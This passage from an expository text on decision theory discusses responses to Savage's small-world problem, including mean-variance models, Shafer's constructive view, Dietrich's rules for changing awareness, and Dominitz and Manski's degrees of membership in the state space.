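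A slightly different assumption produces a well-known formula. Let x be a payment with mean μ, and suppose that the average value of a dollar is 1 − c(x − μ) for some small positive number c, so that it falls as the payment rises above its mean. The gamble is then worth

E[x × (1 − c(x − μ))] = μ − c × Var(x),

its mean minus a penalty proportional to its variance. Bordley and Hazen obtained Allais's mean-variance model as a special case of their own, along with a model by Chew that weights outcomes and one by Bell that allows for elation and disappointment.

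Their result means that a person can break the usual rules for gambles in a small world while obeying Savage's postulates in the grand one. It explains odd choices in laboratories less convincingly, because experimenters often settle the gamble by a random draw, and Savage's reasoning about the drum suggests that such draws are independent of the rest of the subject's life. The explanation could still work if people carry habits from ordinary gambles into the laboratory. Choosing the right nonlinear model also requires knowing how the small world is correlated with what lies outside it, which Savage thought was hard to learn.

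### Giving up the grand world as a standard

Savage's test compares a small world with grand-world preferences that the person is assumed to have already. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, rejects this assumption. He holds that people construct their probabilities and preferences, as well as the small worlds in which they make these judgments. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is only an argument by analogy, which compares the person's problem with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy may not be cogent, and other arguments are sometimes better.

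This account fits Savage's examples well. Jones with his lottery tickets is very much like a gambler, but the husband is not, because the operation affects the value of his prize as well as whether he wins it. The agreement condition could still help him judge the analogy, even if he has no complete set of grand-world preferences to test it against.

But Shafer's approach has no sharp criterion either, since someone must still judge when an analogy is cogent. He also relies on evidence that people often violate the postulates, and argues that Savage's case cannot be separated from this evidence. A defender of Savage could answer that the postulates are meant to correct preferences, including those a person is still forming.

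Other methods of deciding may not avoid the problem either. A person who chooses by telling a story about the future must also decide what to leave out of it. Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, discusses Conviction Narrative Theory, which says that people facing deep uncertainty use narratives to choose. He accuses its proponents of a double standard, because they fault probabilistic theories for failing on grand-world problems but praise their own theory for handling small-world ones.

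Modica goes further than Shafer and argues that Savage's problem does not arise. In his view, everyday decisions do not quite reproduce the grand decision in miniature, so there is no reason to justify them by comparison with it. He studies them as they are, using the number α described earlier to represent the person's trust in the model. This avoids taking the grand world too seriously, but someone may trust a bad model completely.

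### Changing the description

The philosopher James Joyce (1999), in *Decision Problems*, keeps Savage's distinction between acts, states and outcomes, but follows the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in treating all three as propositions. One benefit for small worlds is that a person can value a combined proposition such as "Jones wins the convertible and his brother wins a car" without assuming that the convertible is worth the same whatever the brother wins. The drawback is that preferences alone do not generally determine a unique probability in Jeffrey's theory.

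Joyce also used small worlds to criticize causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about. In David Lewis's version, each state specifies how everything the person cares about depends on what they do. Joyce argued that this version does not apply to the small-world decisions people really face. In *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), Reuben Stern uses causal models to build a variant of Lewis's theory that is meant to apply to them. This dispute is about how to represent the effects of an act, so resolving it would not show that Q equals P.

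Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, relates small worlds to one another instead of comparing each with a person's grand-world preferences. His agent can describe states and outcomes more or less finely, and can also fail to think of some altogether. One of his examples is a planner who is choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island and has not thought of a tsunami. The agent has a separate set of preferences for each level of awareness. From six axioms, Dietrich proved that the agent maximizes expected utility at every level and revises the numbers according to three rules:

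- R1: the utilities of outcomes that remain in the description change only in their zero and unit.
- R2: the probabilities of events that remain in the description all change by the same factor.
- R3: enough events have probabilities that never change, which Dietrich interprets as objective risks.

If the planner gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to "no earthquake" and "earthquake", and then adds a tsunami as a separate state with probability 0.1, R2 lowers the old probabilities to 0.63 and 0.27. If awareness never changes, the theorem reduces to Savage's.

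These rules keep people consistent as they refine their descriptions, but they can also preserve a mistake. Suppose the husband first describes his prizes as "$100" and "nothing", and his bets imply a 5/6 chance that his wife will survive. He then notices that the money is worth less to him without her, and divides each outcome according to whether she is alive. The states have not changed, so by R2 the probabilities of survival and death must keep their ratio. Since they still add up to 1, neither can change. Savage would want the 5/6 to fall to 1/2, but if the husband made that correction, he would break at least one of Dietrich's axioms.

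### States that nobody listed

In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2026) apply Savage's term to a different problem. They use "small world" for a decision in which the person is sure that the true state is on their list of possible states, and they are concerned that it might not be. Savage grouped states without removing any, so this problem could arise even if every small world were a real microcosm.

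They propose to give each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which measures how far it belongs on the list. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to 1, so the person can raise one without lowering the others. They also allow a leftover state, "none of the above", for which the person sets limits on how good or bad the result could be.

Dominitz and Manski then tested three ways of choosing, each of which weights the results in a state by that state's degree of membership. One of their requirements was that raising a state's membership should not make a person abandon a chosen act that would be best in that state. Maximizing expected welfare always met their requirements, as did minimizing the largest regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best result possible in a state. Choosing the act with the best worst case often did not meet them.

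Dominitz and Manski's work also qualifies Savage's remark that taking the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. By a larger world, Savage meant one described in more detail, whereas Dominitz and Manski consider a list with more possibilities. They warn that an unrealistically long list can make a poor act look defensible, because an act that is worse in every realistic state may be better in a fanciful one. Probabilities can make the fanciful state negligible, but a person who looks only at the largest regret gives it full weight unless its degree of membership in the list is low. The person must set that degree by judgment, and Dominitz and Manski had conceded in earlier work that advice to use a "realistic" list is empty until someone explains what "realistic" means.
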